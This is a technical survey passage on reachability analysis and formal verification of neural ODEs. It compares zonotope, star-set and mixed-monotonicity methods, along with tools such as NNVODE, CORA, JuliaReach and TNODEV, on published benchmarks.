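Bounding the remainder requires bounds on all second derivatives of f. Each of the n outputs has a symmetric n × n matrix of second derivatives, so there are n²(n + 1)/2 different functions to bound, which is 6 for two states, 40 for four and 936 for twelve. For an ODE block with 676 states, the size in NNVODE's smallest convolutional image classifier, there would be about 155 million. That classifier avoids the problem because its dynamics are linear. In a network with one hidden tanh layer, each second derivative is a sum over all hidden neurons. With a second hidden layer, it involves sums of products, which interval arithmetic bounds more loosely.

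Such bounds can be very loose even for a simple function. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, approximated 1/(1 + x²) by a quadratic and bounded the error in the usual way, with interval arithmetic on the third derivative. On the interval from −4 to 4, this bound was 967 times larger than the best of several other valid bounds.

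Polynomial zonotopes require extra computation to multiply factors. If the number of generators stays proportional to n, a quadratic map with n outputs takes on the order of n⁴ operations in Kochdumper and Althoff's sparse format, compared with n⁵ in their older format. A linear map takes on the order of n³ operations in either format.

Splitting the starting set reduces the remainder, since a set half as wide has a remainder a quarter as large. But halving every coordinate of a 12-dimensional box gives 4,096 boxes, each needing its own run. Splitting only the worst coordinate doubles the number of boxes each round. That helps if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a trained network.

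Despite these computational demands, reachability tools can handle some ordinary differential equations with ten state variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition in which CORA verified a traffic scenario of this size in 152 seconds, using linearisation, time steps of 0.005 and zonotopes of order 20. JuliaReach, another reachability tool, took 32 seconds. But the scenario's simple car model contains only a few sines, cosines and tangents, so most of its second derivatives are zero. In a densely connected network, each output depends on each state through all the hidden neurons, so few if any second derivatives are zero.

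### The damped oscillator

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured the effect of dimension on a model of a damped oscillator. An ordinary layer maps two inputs to the starting state, an ODE block with two hidden layers of 20 neurons moves the state to t = 1, and another ordinary layer returns two outputs. They trained versions with zero, one or two added dimensions, giving the ODE block two, three or four state variables. The design is based on the input-layer augmented neural ODE of Massaroli and colleagues, in which the first layer produces the added dimensions. Each run had a two-hour limit on a desktop computer.

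They compared four of CORA's methods. Two use zonotopes and two use polynomial zonotopes. In each pair, one works with parameters that the user fixes in advance and the other adapts them during the run. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report these times in seconds:

| Added dimensions | Zonotope, fixed | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial, fixed | Polynomial, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
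| 1 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 441.0 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

Adding one state multiplied the time by 4.3 for fixed zonotopes and by 7.8 for fixed polynomial zonotopes. Another factor of 7.8 would have taken the latter past 12,000 seconds, far beyond the time limit. Three of the four methods could not handle even a tiny model with four states.

The extra time made little difference to the size of the sets. The adaptive polynomial method gave the smallest sets in both cases it finished, but the differences are visible only in an enlarged plot whose vertical axis spans about 0.0002, while the plots of the whole sets span a few hundredths. The paper therefore uses fixed zonotopes for all later nonlinear blocks.

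The near tie on the oscillator is only weak evidence against using polynomial zonotopes for neural ODEs. The architecture list in the extended version of the paper marks all layers of the oscillator's ODE block with "fc", its label for layers without an activation function. If those labels are correct, the dynamics were linear, the remainder was zero, and the sets had no curvature for a polynomial zonotope to capture. The labels may be a mistake, since the paper presents the test as one of nonlinear blocks. Even then, a single oscillator with mild dynamics is little evidence about how the methods compare on a block that strongly curves its sets.

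### Against other reachability tools

The next test compared NNVODE, using fixed zonotopes, with three other tools on pure neural ODEs, which have no ordinary layers around the ODE block. Two of these tools, Flow* and JuliaReach, use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. Kochdumper and Althoff show that a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent any set that a Taylor model describes. GoTube uses sampling and gives only a statistical guarantee.

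The table gives times in seconds for some of the nonlinear models. The cartpole is a simulated cart that balances a pole under the control of a neural network; the whole system has 12 state variables.

| Model | Time horizon | Input uncertainty | NNVODE | JuliaReach | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, 2 states | 10 | 0.1 | 46.2 | 41.9 | 106.5 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 28.4 | 140.2 |
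| Cartpole | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 67.9 | 3.2 | 183.0 |
| Cartpole | 1 | 0.0001 | 404.3 | 13.8 | 1,590.9 |
| Cartpole | 2 | 0.0001 | 834.7 | 35.5 | 3,065.7 |

Flow* timed out on every nonlinear model. JuliaReach was about as fast as NNVODE on the spiral and more than 20 times faster on the cartpole. It also computed smaller sets than NNVODE on all the nonlinear models. GoTube's sets were usually the largest.

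JuliaReach used polynomials of degree one in the starting state, which retain about as much as a zonotope, so its advantage cannot come from following curved sets. It combined this simple approximation of the set's shape with a more detailed, fifth-order expansion in time, which is probably the right choice for a starting uncertainty of 0.0001. As Geretti and colleagues describe the algorithm, it first computes a Taylor model without any guarantee, then bounds the error with intervals, and accepts the step if a Picard iteration confirms the bound. Otherwise it enlarges the error interval or shortens the step.

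The paper acknowledges that its comparison is limited because its authors are not experts on every tool and tried only three to five parameter settings for each benchmark. The failure of Flow* in particular might be partly due to those settings.

NNVODE needed 404 seconds to follow the cartpole's 12 states for one unit of time, slightly less than the 441 seconds for the four-state oscillator. The two runs differ in network, step length and size of the starting set, so the number of states alone does not predict the running time. A perturbation of 0.0001 is also very small. If the remainder grows with the square of the set's size, a starting set 100 times wider would have a remainder 10,000 times larger.

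A case study on cruise control shows more clearly how much nonlinearity slows the analysis. In the benchmark, a neural network controls a car that follows another. The study replaced the car's equations with a neural ODE trained on simulated data. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one. In all three cases, it proved that the car keeps a safe distance.

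### Random models with two to five states

The last nonlinear test used six small models with random architectures. Each contains two ODE blocks with ordinary layers before, between and after them, and all layers use tanh. The number of ODE states rises from two to five, the number of inputs from one to four. Times are again in seconds:

| Model | ODE states | Uncertainty 0.01 | Uncertainty 0.02 | Uncertainty 0.04 |
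|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 2 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 3 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 4 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| L | 4 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
| XL | 5 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 5 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the ODE states, since the size of the ordinary layers hardly mattered. The 57 seconds for the smallest model at the smallest uncertainty look like start-up time, though the paper doesn't explain them. Their explanation fits most of the table, but not the XL model. Its ODE blocks have the same layer sizes as those of XXL, yet it took five times as long at the largest uncertainty. Presumably its weights stretched or bent the set more. A user could not have predicted the longer time from the architecture.

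The table gives only running times, with no accuracies or safety property. It shows that CORA returned an enclosure for five-dimensional blocks within half an hour, but not whether the enclosure was tight enough to prove any property.

### Better polynomials, same wall

Work from late 2026 clarifies why these enclosures fail, though none of it concerns neural ODEs directly. Xie and Alanwar study discrete-time systems, in which a fixed map takes each state to the next. When they start from a differential equation, they treat one step of the classical Runge–Kutta method as the model. Applied to a neural ODE, their certificates would therefore cover the output of a fixed-step solver, not the exact flow.

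They target the Taylor expansion itself. A Taylor polynomial is very accurate near its centre, but a verifier needs one polynomial that is accurate over a whole set. A Taylor polynomial of tanh can fail to provide this at any degree, because tanh z becomes infinite at z = ±iπ/2 in the complex plane and its Taylor series around zero converges only within that distance. If a neuron's input can be more than about 1.57 from zero, raising the degree eventually makes the error larger. For steeper activations, the series converges over a smaller range.

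Xie and Alanwar keep the polynomial zonotopes but replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. For the sigmoid function on [−4, 4], a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46, several times the function's range, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044. On single random layers of 16 tanh neurons, Taylor enclosures were 2% wider than Chebyshev enclosures for inputs within 0.5 of their centre and 13 times wider for inputs within 4.

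Over many steps the gain is much smaller. On a damped oscillator and similar systems, the Chebyshev version could start from sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could before its enclosure blew up. The ratio reached 1.67 for a mechanical system with a tanh network as controller. The difference can still determine whether a proof succeeds. On one oscillator, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted all 100 steps and proved the safety property. But on standard competition benchmarks with their published starting sets, the two versions agreed to eight digits. Part of the original advantage came from loose remainder bounds in the Taylor baseline. Tightening them reduced the ratios from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22.

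The wrapping effect is largely what limits both versions, since the pipeline encloses part of the set in a box at each step. In one family of systems, the true sets stayed within a width of 1 and eventually contracted to a point, but both enclosures exploded once the box reached a width of about 1. Xie and Alanwar propose Lohner's QR method as the remedy but leave it to future work.

Another 2026 experiment suggests that this remedy alone may not be enough. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) trained ordinary networks to predict the fill levels of two connected tanks four seconds ahead. They then applied each network to its own output up to 40 times, propagating a zonotope without enclosing the whole set in a box. This model is also discrete-time. A differential equation generated the training data, but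 the verifier handled only a stacked-layer network.

With three layers, the enclosures stayed finite, and after 33 steps they were 4.3 times as large as the set of sampled states. With eight layers, their median size passed a million after 11 steps and reached about 10^37 after 30. Meanwhile, the sampled states converged, with their spread shrinking by a factor of more than 10,000. Of the 60 runs, 19 stayed below a size of 10 and 41 exceeded 1,000. This split is roughly what one would expect if there is a threshold in the size of the set, as in the simple model above.

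Fingerhut and colleagues tested whether order reduction caused this growth by raising the permitted order from 20 to 200 in a smaller set of runs on the tanks and a pendulum. After 20 steps the enclosures were about ten times smaller, a small improvement relative to the growth. The median step at which they became 100 times too large did not change for either system. The researchers caution that this holds only for the networks they trained, but the results suggest that the cause is the error that the activations add at every layer, which more generators do not remove. A neural ODE verifier that linearises f adds the same kind of error at every time step.

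## MNIST classifiers with a linear ODE layer

NNVODE took minutes to follow the cartpole's 12 states, even from a tiny starting set. It also verified classifiers of handwritten digits whose ODE blocks have up to 2,704 states, with every pixel of the image uncertain. These larger models were easier to analyze because their ODE blocks contain no activation functions.

A network without activation functions is a chain of affine maps, which collapses into a single one. With two layers, the ODE block becomes

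dx/dt = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Ax + b, where A = W₂W₁ and b = W₂b₁ + b₂.

This is a linear differential equation, and its flow has a closed form.

### From the matrix exponential to one affine layer

If b were zero, the solution would be x(T) = e^(AT) x(0), with the same matrix exponential that CORA applies to the linear part of each step. To include b, append a coordinate to the state that always equals 1. Write z = (x, 1) and

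Ā = [A, b; 0, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then dz/dt = (Ax + b, 0) = Āz, so z(T) = e^(ĀT) z(0). The bottom row of Ā is zero, and so is that of each of its powers, so only the identity contributes to the bottom row of the exponential's series. Therefore

e^(ĀT) = [M, c; 0, 1]

for some matrix M and vector c. The upper rows of z(T) give

x(T) = M x(0) + c.

Here M equals e^(AT), and c is the contribution of b up to time T. For the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −x + 1 with T = 1, M is about 0.37 and c about 0.63, so every state moves about 63% of the way to the resting point at 1.

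A verifier computes M and c once per network, then treats the ODE block as an affine layer. It takes no time steps, so it needs no a priori enclosure and has no truncation error to bound. The result holds for the exact flow. If the deployed model uses a fixed-step solver, the verifier can replace M with the solver's matrix. For example, N Euler steps multiply the state by (I + hA)^N and add a constant, which is again an affine layer.

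This method is exact only in real arithmetic, although VeriVITAL's *Neural ODEs* describes it as exact and fast. That tutorial comes from the developers of NNV, the tool that NNVODE extends. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) distinguish numerical methods, which accept floating-point error, from validated methods, which keep guaranteed bounds throughout. They chose a numerical method because validated ones are slower and often fail on large systems.

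These blocks are also simpler than their number of states suggests. In all three convolutional models, the network inside the ODE has a hidden layer of only ten neurons, so A has rank at most 10. Every term of the series for M after the identity contains A, so M − I also has rank at most 10. In the model with 676 states, at least 666 independent linear combinations of the states therefore only shift over the whole run by a constant that is the same for every image.

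### Why a star keeps what a box loses

The convolutional models first pass the image through two convolutional layers, each followed by a rescaling and a ReLU. NNV propagates the set of possible images through these layers as a star set. In the notation of Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, which describes the current version of the tool, a star set is

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q },

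with an anchor c, generators v_i and a list of linear inequalities on the factors α_i. If the inequalities only keep each factor between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With further inequalities it can represent any convex polytope.

An affine layer transforms a star's anchor and generators as it does a zonotope's, and leaves the star's inequalities unchanged. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, prove that the new star is exactly the image of the old one. *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) gives the corresponding rule for dx/dt = Ax, whose flow over time T multiplies the anchor and the generators by e^(AT). A linear ODE block therefore maps a star to another star with no over-approximation.

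The extra inequalities come from the ReLUs. When a neuron's input y can have either sign, an exact method splits the star in two, as in branch and bound. The approximate method keeps one star and represents the neuron's output by a new factor α. The upper limit on α is the line from linear bound propagation, and the lower limits are 0 and y. These limits form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Antal and colleagues note that no convex set of linear constraints on a single neuron is tighter. NNVODE used this approximation, so it is still an incomplete verifier, but all the looseness comes from the encoder rather than the ODE block.

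A two-dimensional example shows that a box loses information in the ODE block. Take dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ with T = 1. This flow stretches the sum of the two states by a factor of e and shrinks their difference by the same factor. Its matrix M has the rows (1.543, 1.175) and (1.175, 1.543). Suppose the encoder produces a box of half-width 0.1 around (1, 0.5), and the classifier picks the first class when x₁(1) > x₂(1).

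The star after the block has the anchor (2.131, 1.947) and the generators (0.154, 0.118) and (0.118, 0.154). The margin is

x₁ − x₂ = 0.184 + 0.037α₁ − 0.037α₂,

which is at least 0.110, so the classification is robust. To find such a minimum for a star with many inequalities, the verifier solves a linear program.

The tightest box around the same set has half-width 0.1 · (1.543 + 1.175) = 0.272 in each coordinate. Its smallest margin is (2.131 − 0.272) − (1.947 + 0.272) = −0.36, so the proof fails. Both intervals are as narrow as possible, but the box also includes points that combine the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂. In the set itself, x₁ and x₂ reach their lowest values from the same starting point.

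### Six classifiers, 50 images per test

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested six MNIST classifiers, each with one linear ODE block. Three consist of fully connected layers and have small ODE blocks, and three have convolutional encoders. For each kind of perturbation they drew 50 images at random and tried to prove that the predicted class could not change. In the first three tests, every pixel could change by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. (The paper's text gives the smallest radius as 0.05, but its results table gives 0.5.)

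| Model | ODE states | Test accuracy | Robust at 0.5 | Robust at 1 | Robust at 2 | Seconds per image at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 97.0% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0.12 |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.50 |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 97.1% | 98% | 96% | 86% | 17.6 |
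| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 293.8 |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,736 |

In three further tests, only 80 of the 784 pixels could change, but by 2.55, 12.75 or 25.5, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the full range. The small convolutional model was again the weakest, with 98%, 94% and 78%. The two larger convolutional models reached 100% in all three tests too.

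Each image accounts for two percentage points, so the differences are less precise than they look. A result of 43 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 93%. The test also included no search for counterexamples, so it is unclear whether the seven images not certified for the small convolutional model at radius 2 are vulnerable or the encoder's bounds were too loose.

The paper counts a model as robust at an image if its prediction stays the same, whether or not that prediction is correct, so these percentages are not quite certified accuracies. The large convolutional model has a robustness of 100%, but its certified accuracy over the whole test set cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 96.0%.

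Analyzing the linear ODE block takes little computation compared with a nonlinear one, but the time for the full analysis still rises steeply with model size. The large convolutional model has 4 times as many states as the small one, and analyzing it takes about 100 times as long, almost half an hour per image.

### Boxes against stars at half a grey level

Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0, the NNV release that incorporated NNVODE's methods, on the small and medium convolutional models. They used the first 50 test images and allowed every pixel to change by 0.5.

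TNODEV's general interval method proved nothing when all pixels could change, and took about 26 minutes per image when only one pixel could change. Sayed and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect over the integration time. For this comparison, they therefore gave TNODEV the closed formula, which maps a box with half-widths r to one with half-widths |M|r. NNV 2.0 processed the encoder and the output layer in both pipelines. Before the ODE block, TNODEV replaced the star with a box, using either linear programs that account for the star's inequalities ("tight") or a quick bound that ignores them ("fast").

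| Model | Method | Verified, of 50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 676 states | NNV 2.0, stars | 49 | 10.8 |
| | TNODEV, tight boxes | 29 | 23.0 |
| | TNODEV, fast boxes | 29 | 2.2 |
| Medium, 1,690 states | NNV 2.0, stars | 50 | 166.4 |
| | TNODEV, tight boxes | 30 | 35.9 |
| | TNODEV, fast boxes | 30 | 0.83 |

On the medium model, the fast boxes were 200 times faster than the stars but failed to verify 20 images that the stars verified. On the small model, the tight boxes were slower than the stars and still verified 20 fewer images.

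On representative images, the total width of the box grew by a factor of 6.9 in the small model's ODE block and 8.4 in the medium model's. This growth comes from the matrix M. If all starting widths are equal, the width of state i is multiplied by the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. The largest row sum is 10.5 for the small model and 14.1 for the medium one, so no state's final width can exceed the largest starting width by more than those factors.

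Given the box of states entering the ODE layer, each final state can vary by that much, just as each state in the two-dimensional example did spread by a factor of 2.7, so the widening alone does not make the bounds loose. The proof fails because the bound calculation at the output layer adds up hundreds of wide intervals as though every state could take its worst value at once.

Partly because the tight and fast boxes verified the same number of images, Sayed and colleagues conclude that the gap between the tools comes entirely from the ODE block. The evidence does not quite support this, because both variants turn the star into a box before the ODE block, which discards the dependencies between neighbouring features that share pixels. The comparison cannot separate this loss from the loss at the block's output.

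Doubling the radius to 1 cut the number of images TNODEV verified with boxes to 1 of 50 on each model. The stars had verified 96% and 100% at this radius in the 2022 test. If box widths grow roughly in proportion to the radius, almost all of TNODEV's successful proofs at 0.5 had already used more than half of the available margin.

### The ODE block disappears into the output layer

The box at the end of the ODE block is avoidable. The output layer computes the class scores as Wx(T) + d, and substituting the formula for x(T) gives

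scores = (WM) x(0) + (Wc + d).

A verifier can multiply the matrices first and then apply the product to the starting box. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the margin's coefficients (1, −1) by M gives (0.368, −0.368). The smallest margin over the starting box is then 0.110, the same as with the star. Sayed and colleagues did not test this variant, so nobody knows how many of the 20 images it would recover.

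Bak and colleagues use the same idea to analyse very large systems. The full matrix exponential for a million states would take up about 8 terabytes, but a safety property usually depends on only a few combinations of the states. They compute just those combinations, running one simulation of the transposed equation for each. Ten simulations would be enough for a digit classifier. They analysed a heat-diffusion model with a billion states, helped by its sparse dynamics and other favourable structure.

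Multiplying the matrices eliminates the differential equation and turns each convolutional model into a network with two convolutional layers and a linear output layer. This network gives the same scores as the original on every image, so any verifier for stacked-layer networks could have produced these robustness results. The radii are small for such networks. Tumlin and colleagues verified a small residual network for MNIST on all 25 images they tried, at every radius up to 8.

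The percentages are therefore weak evidence about networks with nonlinear ODE layers. With tanh in the ODE block, no single M holds for all inputs, and the verifier has to return to time steps and remainder bounds. None of NNVODE's nonlinear test models was an image classifier. Bournez and colleagues prove that even for piecewise-linear dynamics with only five states, it is undecidable whether a discretised trajectory enters a target region when the number of steps is unlimited.

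## Interval bounds with input splitting: mixed monotonicity and TNODEV

Boxes lose more information than zonotopes or stars, but they take so little computation that a verifier can use thousands of them. It can cut the starting set into small boxes, bound each one separately, and cut again wherever a bound is too loose. TNODEV does this for neural ODEs. Its default bounds come from continuous-time mixed monotonicity, a technique from control theory that also works for nonlinear f.

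### Two trajectories that enclose the rest

For some differential equations, two simulations are enough to bound every trajectory that starts in a given box. This works when raising one state variable never lowers the rate of change of another, meaning that all off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero or positive. A trajectory that starts above another in every coordinate then stays above it, so the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the starting box enclose all the others. The box between their end points is the tightest possible because both end points are reachable.

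A trained network almost always mixes positive and negative influences. Mixed monotonicity copes with this by doubling the number of states. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, apply it to neural ODEs in three steps:

1. Enclose the reachable tube in a box, and bound every entry of the Jacobian over that box with interval arithmetic.
2. Use these bounds to build a decomposition function g(x, x̂) with g(x, x) = f(x). Its i-th component must never fall when x_j rises for a j ≠ i, and must never rise when any x̂_j rises.
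3. Solve the system dx/dt = g(x, x̂), dx̂/dt = g(x̂, x), which has 2n states, with x starting at the lower corner of the input box and x̂ at the upper corner. At time T, they are the lower and upper corners of a box that contains the reachable set.

To see why no trajectory escapes, write l(t) and u(t) for the two halves of the solution. Suppose that a trajectory z(t) inside the box touches the lower bound in coordinate i, so that z_i = l_i. Replacing z by l in the first argument of g_i can only lower the other coordinates, and replacing z by u in the second can only raise them. Neither change can increase g_i, so

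f_i(z) = g_i(z, z) ≥ g_i(l, u) = dl_i/dt.

The trajectory rises at least as fast as the bound and cannot fall through it. The same argument works at the upper bound.

The Jacobian bounds determine how to build g. If the entry for the effect of state j on the rate of state i is positive throughout the tube, g_i uses x_j. If it is negative throughout, g_i uses x̂_j. If the bounds allow either sign, the method shifts the entry. For an entry between −1 and 3, it keeps x_j inside f_i and adds x_j − x̂_j. This term is zero when x = x̂, and it moves the derivative with respect to x_j into the range from 0 to 4. The shift makes the box wider. If the entry actually equals 2 everywhere, a width w in state j should add 2w to the growth rate of state i's width, but the shifted system adds 4w.

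The method places no sign condition on how the i-th component of g depends on x_i, because z_i and l_i are equal at the point of contact. This lets the method keep the contraction that Moore's direct method loses. For dx/dt = −x, the decomposition function is −x, both bounds decay, and the box at T = 1 is the exact [0.37, 0.74].

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, applies the idea beyond differential equations, to stacked-layer networks with any Lipschitz-continuous activation. He bounds every sequence of consecutive layers separately and intersects the results.

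### The rotation still grows like e^t

The rotation dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x has a constant Jacobian, so every sign is known and no shift is necessary. The rate of x falls as y rises, so the lower bound of x has to use the upper bound of y. The doubled system is

dx/dt = −ŷ, dy/dt = x, dx̂/dt = −y, dŷ/dt = x̂.

Subtracting the lower bounds from the upper ones gives the widths w_x = x̂ − x and w_y = ŷ − y, which obey

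dw_x/dt = w_y, dw_y/dt = w_x.

For a starting square of width w, both widths equal w e^t. Over a full turn they grow by a factor of e^(2π) ≈ 535, which re-boxing also approaches as its steps get shorter. The method needs only one solver call, but its box stays axis-aligned at every instant, so wrapping adds overestimation continuously.

Splitting can compensate for this growth because the final width is proportional to the starting width. In the earlier example, the starting set is a square of half-width 0.05 around (1, 0), and the final x must be positive. One call gives a half-width of about 27, which is too wide to prove this. Repeated halving succeeds once each side is divided into 32 pieces, which makes 1,024 boxes. Each further unit of time multiplies the number of boxes needed for a given final width by e² ≈ 7.4. For a system of six independent rotations, which has 12 states, the factor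 would be e^12, about 163,000.

### Restarting, and following only the boundary

Sayed and colleagues tested three variants on two small models, a nonlinear spiral with two states and the fixed-point attractor, which has five. The single-step variant integrates the doubled system once from 0 to T. The incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the box it has reached. The boundary variant runs the method on each face of the starting box. Lower tightness scores below mean tighter bounds, and the attractor's scores are for its first two states.

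| Method | Spiral, seconds | Spiral, score | Attractor, seconds | Attractor, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 |
| NNV 2.0, whole set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 |

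On the spiral, the single-step variant was 30 times faster than CORA, but its bounds were far looser. On the attractor, it was 16 times faster than CORA, and the tightness of its bounds fell between that of CORA and NNV 2.0. The 2025 paper's slides list a speedup of 131 times for the single-step variant on the attractor, but this is measured against CORA's boundary run.

On the spiral, the incremental variant took 96 times as long as the single-step one, with no improvement. The doubled system's future depends only on its current state, so restarting it from the box it has reached continues the same trajectory. A restart helps only if a shorter tube determines the sign of a previously uncertain Jacobian entry, or at least narrows the entry's bounds.

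Another version, sampled-data mixed monotonicity, bounds the derivative of the flow Φ_T instead of that of f, so it boxes the set only once, at the end. This would suit the rotation perfectly, because the derivative of a full turn is the identity matrix. But for a trained network, the verifier must first bound the derivative of an unknown flow. The single-step form of this version halved the spiral's score to 12.14 but raised the attractor's from 2.29 to 33.57.

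The boundary variant halved the spiral's score, and the rotation suggests why. An edge of the square has width w in one direction and zero in the other. These widths grow as w cosh t and w sinh t, which both approach half of w e^t, so the growth is still exponential. The gain shrinks as the dimension grows, since a face of a d-dimensional box is flat in only one of d directions. If all states influence each other equally, the long-run widths are multiplied by (d − 1)/d, which is one half for two states and four fifths for five.

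### When a boundary saves time

Running a method only on a set's boundary can save time when the verifier would otherwise have to split the whole set. The boundary run can also be slower, because a box with five states has ten faces. CORA took eight times as long on the attractor's boundary as on the whole set. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, measured the time saved on the nonlinear spiral with a starting square of width 1 and a time horizon of 6. Using CORA's zonotopes, they proved safety with 16 pieces of the boundary in 221 seconds. Splitting the whole square into 16 pieces was not enough, and the proof needed 49 pieces and 671 seconds. Both successful runs took just under 14 seconds per piece, so the 67% reduction in time came entirely from using fewer pieces.

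With k pieces along each axis, the full d-dimensional box has k^d pieces and its boundary has about 2d·k^(d−1), so the boundary has fewer only if k exceeds 2d. In two dimensions that means more than four pieces per axis, which is common. In twelve dimensions it means more than 24, and the full box would then have over 10^16 pieces. Faces are flatter and may need fewer cuts, as they did on the spiral, but that cannot offset counts this large.

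A neural ODE has the advantage that its flow is always one-to-one, whereas the verifier has to check this property region by region for an ordinary network. Liang and colleagues divided the input square of a network with two inputs and seven hidden neurons into 40,000 cells. They used interval bounds on the Jacobian determinant to show that the network was invertible on enough cells to reduce the reachability computation to 9,071 of them.

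### TNODEV's loop

TNODEV uses mixed monotonicity within a search. It first simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the starting box to check for violations of the property. If a trajectory violates the property, TNODEV returns "falsified" with that trajectory.

Otherwise, TNODEV puts the starting box in a queue. It then repeatedly takes a box from the queue, bounds its final states, and checks whether they all satisfy the property. If they do, it marks the box as safe. If not, it cuts the box in half along one coordinate and puts both halves back. If the queue empties, the property holds for the whole starting set, and TNODEV returns "safe". If it reaches a limit on iterations or time first, it returns "unknown". Since no box depends on the result for another, several processor cores can work on the queue at once.

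The choice of coordinate matters a great deal, and Sayed and colleagues compare three rules:

- The naive rule cuts the widest side of the box.
- The sensitivity rule multiplies each side's half-width r_i by the largest absolute value that any entry in column i of the Jacobian can take over the box, and cuts where the product is largest. It needs one extra bound on the Jacobian but no extra reachability call.
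- The gradient rule shifts the centre of the box slightly along each coordinate, recomputes the final box, and cuts where its total width changes most. This takes n extra reachability calls for every cut.

They tested the rules on six models with limits of 5,000 iterations and two hours. The cells give the number of iterations and the total time.

| Model | States | Naive | Sensitivity | Gradient |
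|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31, 6.8 s | 29, 6.5 s | unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5, 15.6 s | 3, 10.8 s | 11, 47.0 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 17, 53.8 s | 9, 34.5 s | 3, 53.8 s |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037, 2.7 min | 63, 56 s | unknown |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15, 4.8 min | 7, 2.7 min | unknown |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 41, 20.0 min | 37, 29.6 min | unknown |

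The cartpole shows the benefit of choosing well which coordinate to split. All 12 sides of its starting box have the same width, so the naive rule splits the coordinates in turn, including those that hardly matter. It ended with 1,019 safe boxes, close to the 1,024 that ten rounds of halving would produce. The sensitivity rule ended with 32, as many as five rounds would produce. But on the nonlinear cruise-control model, the sensitivity rule took 50% longer than the naive rule, despite using slightly fewer iterations.

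The gradient rule's failure on the linear spiral may follow from its definition. In a linear system, the width of the final box depends on the widths of the starting box but not on the position of its centre, so all the gradients are zero and rounding errors determine where to cut. Sayed and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to local estimates that get stuck in poor splits.

The cartpole proof covers 12 states, but the property is easy in one respect, because the bounds could grow a lot without breaking the proof. The starting box is only 0.0002 wide, and the safe box, which Sayed and colleagues chose themselves, is at least 150 times as wide in every coordinate. For cruise control, a single reachability call proved the property on the original range of starting speeds, so they had to widen that range to test the loop at all.

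### Fast calls and wide boxes

Sayed and colleagues also compared single calls, without splitting, on the two small nonlinear models. They measured the size of each enclosure by its geometric mean width, the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Tool | Spiral, mean width | Spiral, seconds | Attractor, mean width | Attractor, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
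| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 | 0.022 | 12.34 |

On the spiral, TNODEV was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA, but its box was about four times as wide on average. On the attractor, it was 7 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 39 times faster than CORA, and its box was narrower than NNV 2.0's and 1.4 times as wide as CORA's.

The attractor suits boxes well because the first two of its five states have no influence on the other three, so little excess can circulate among the states. The comparison with NNV 2.0 also somewhat understates how tight the stars are, because Sayed and colleagues measured the box around each star instead of the star itself. Mean width makes differences in volume look small. CORA's set on the attractor had between a fifth and a quarter of the volume of TNODEV's box.

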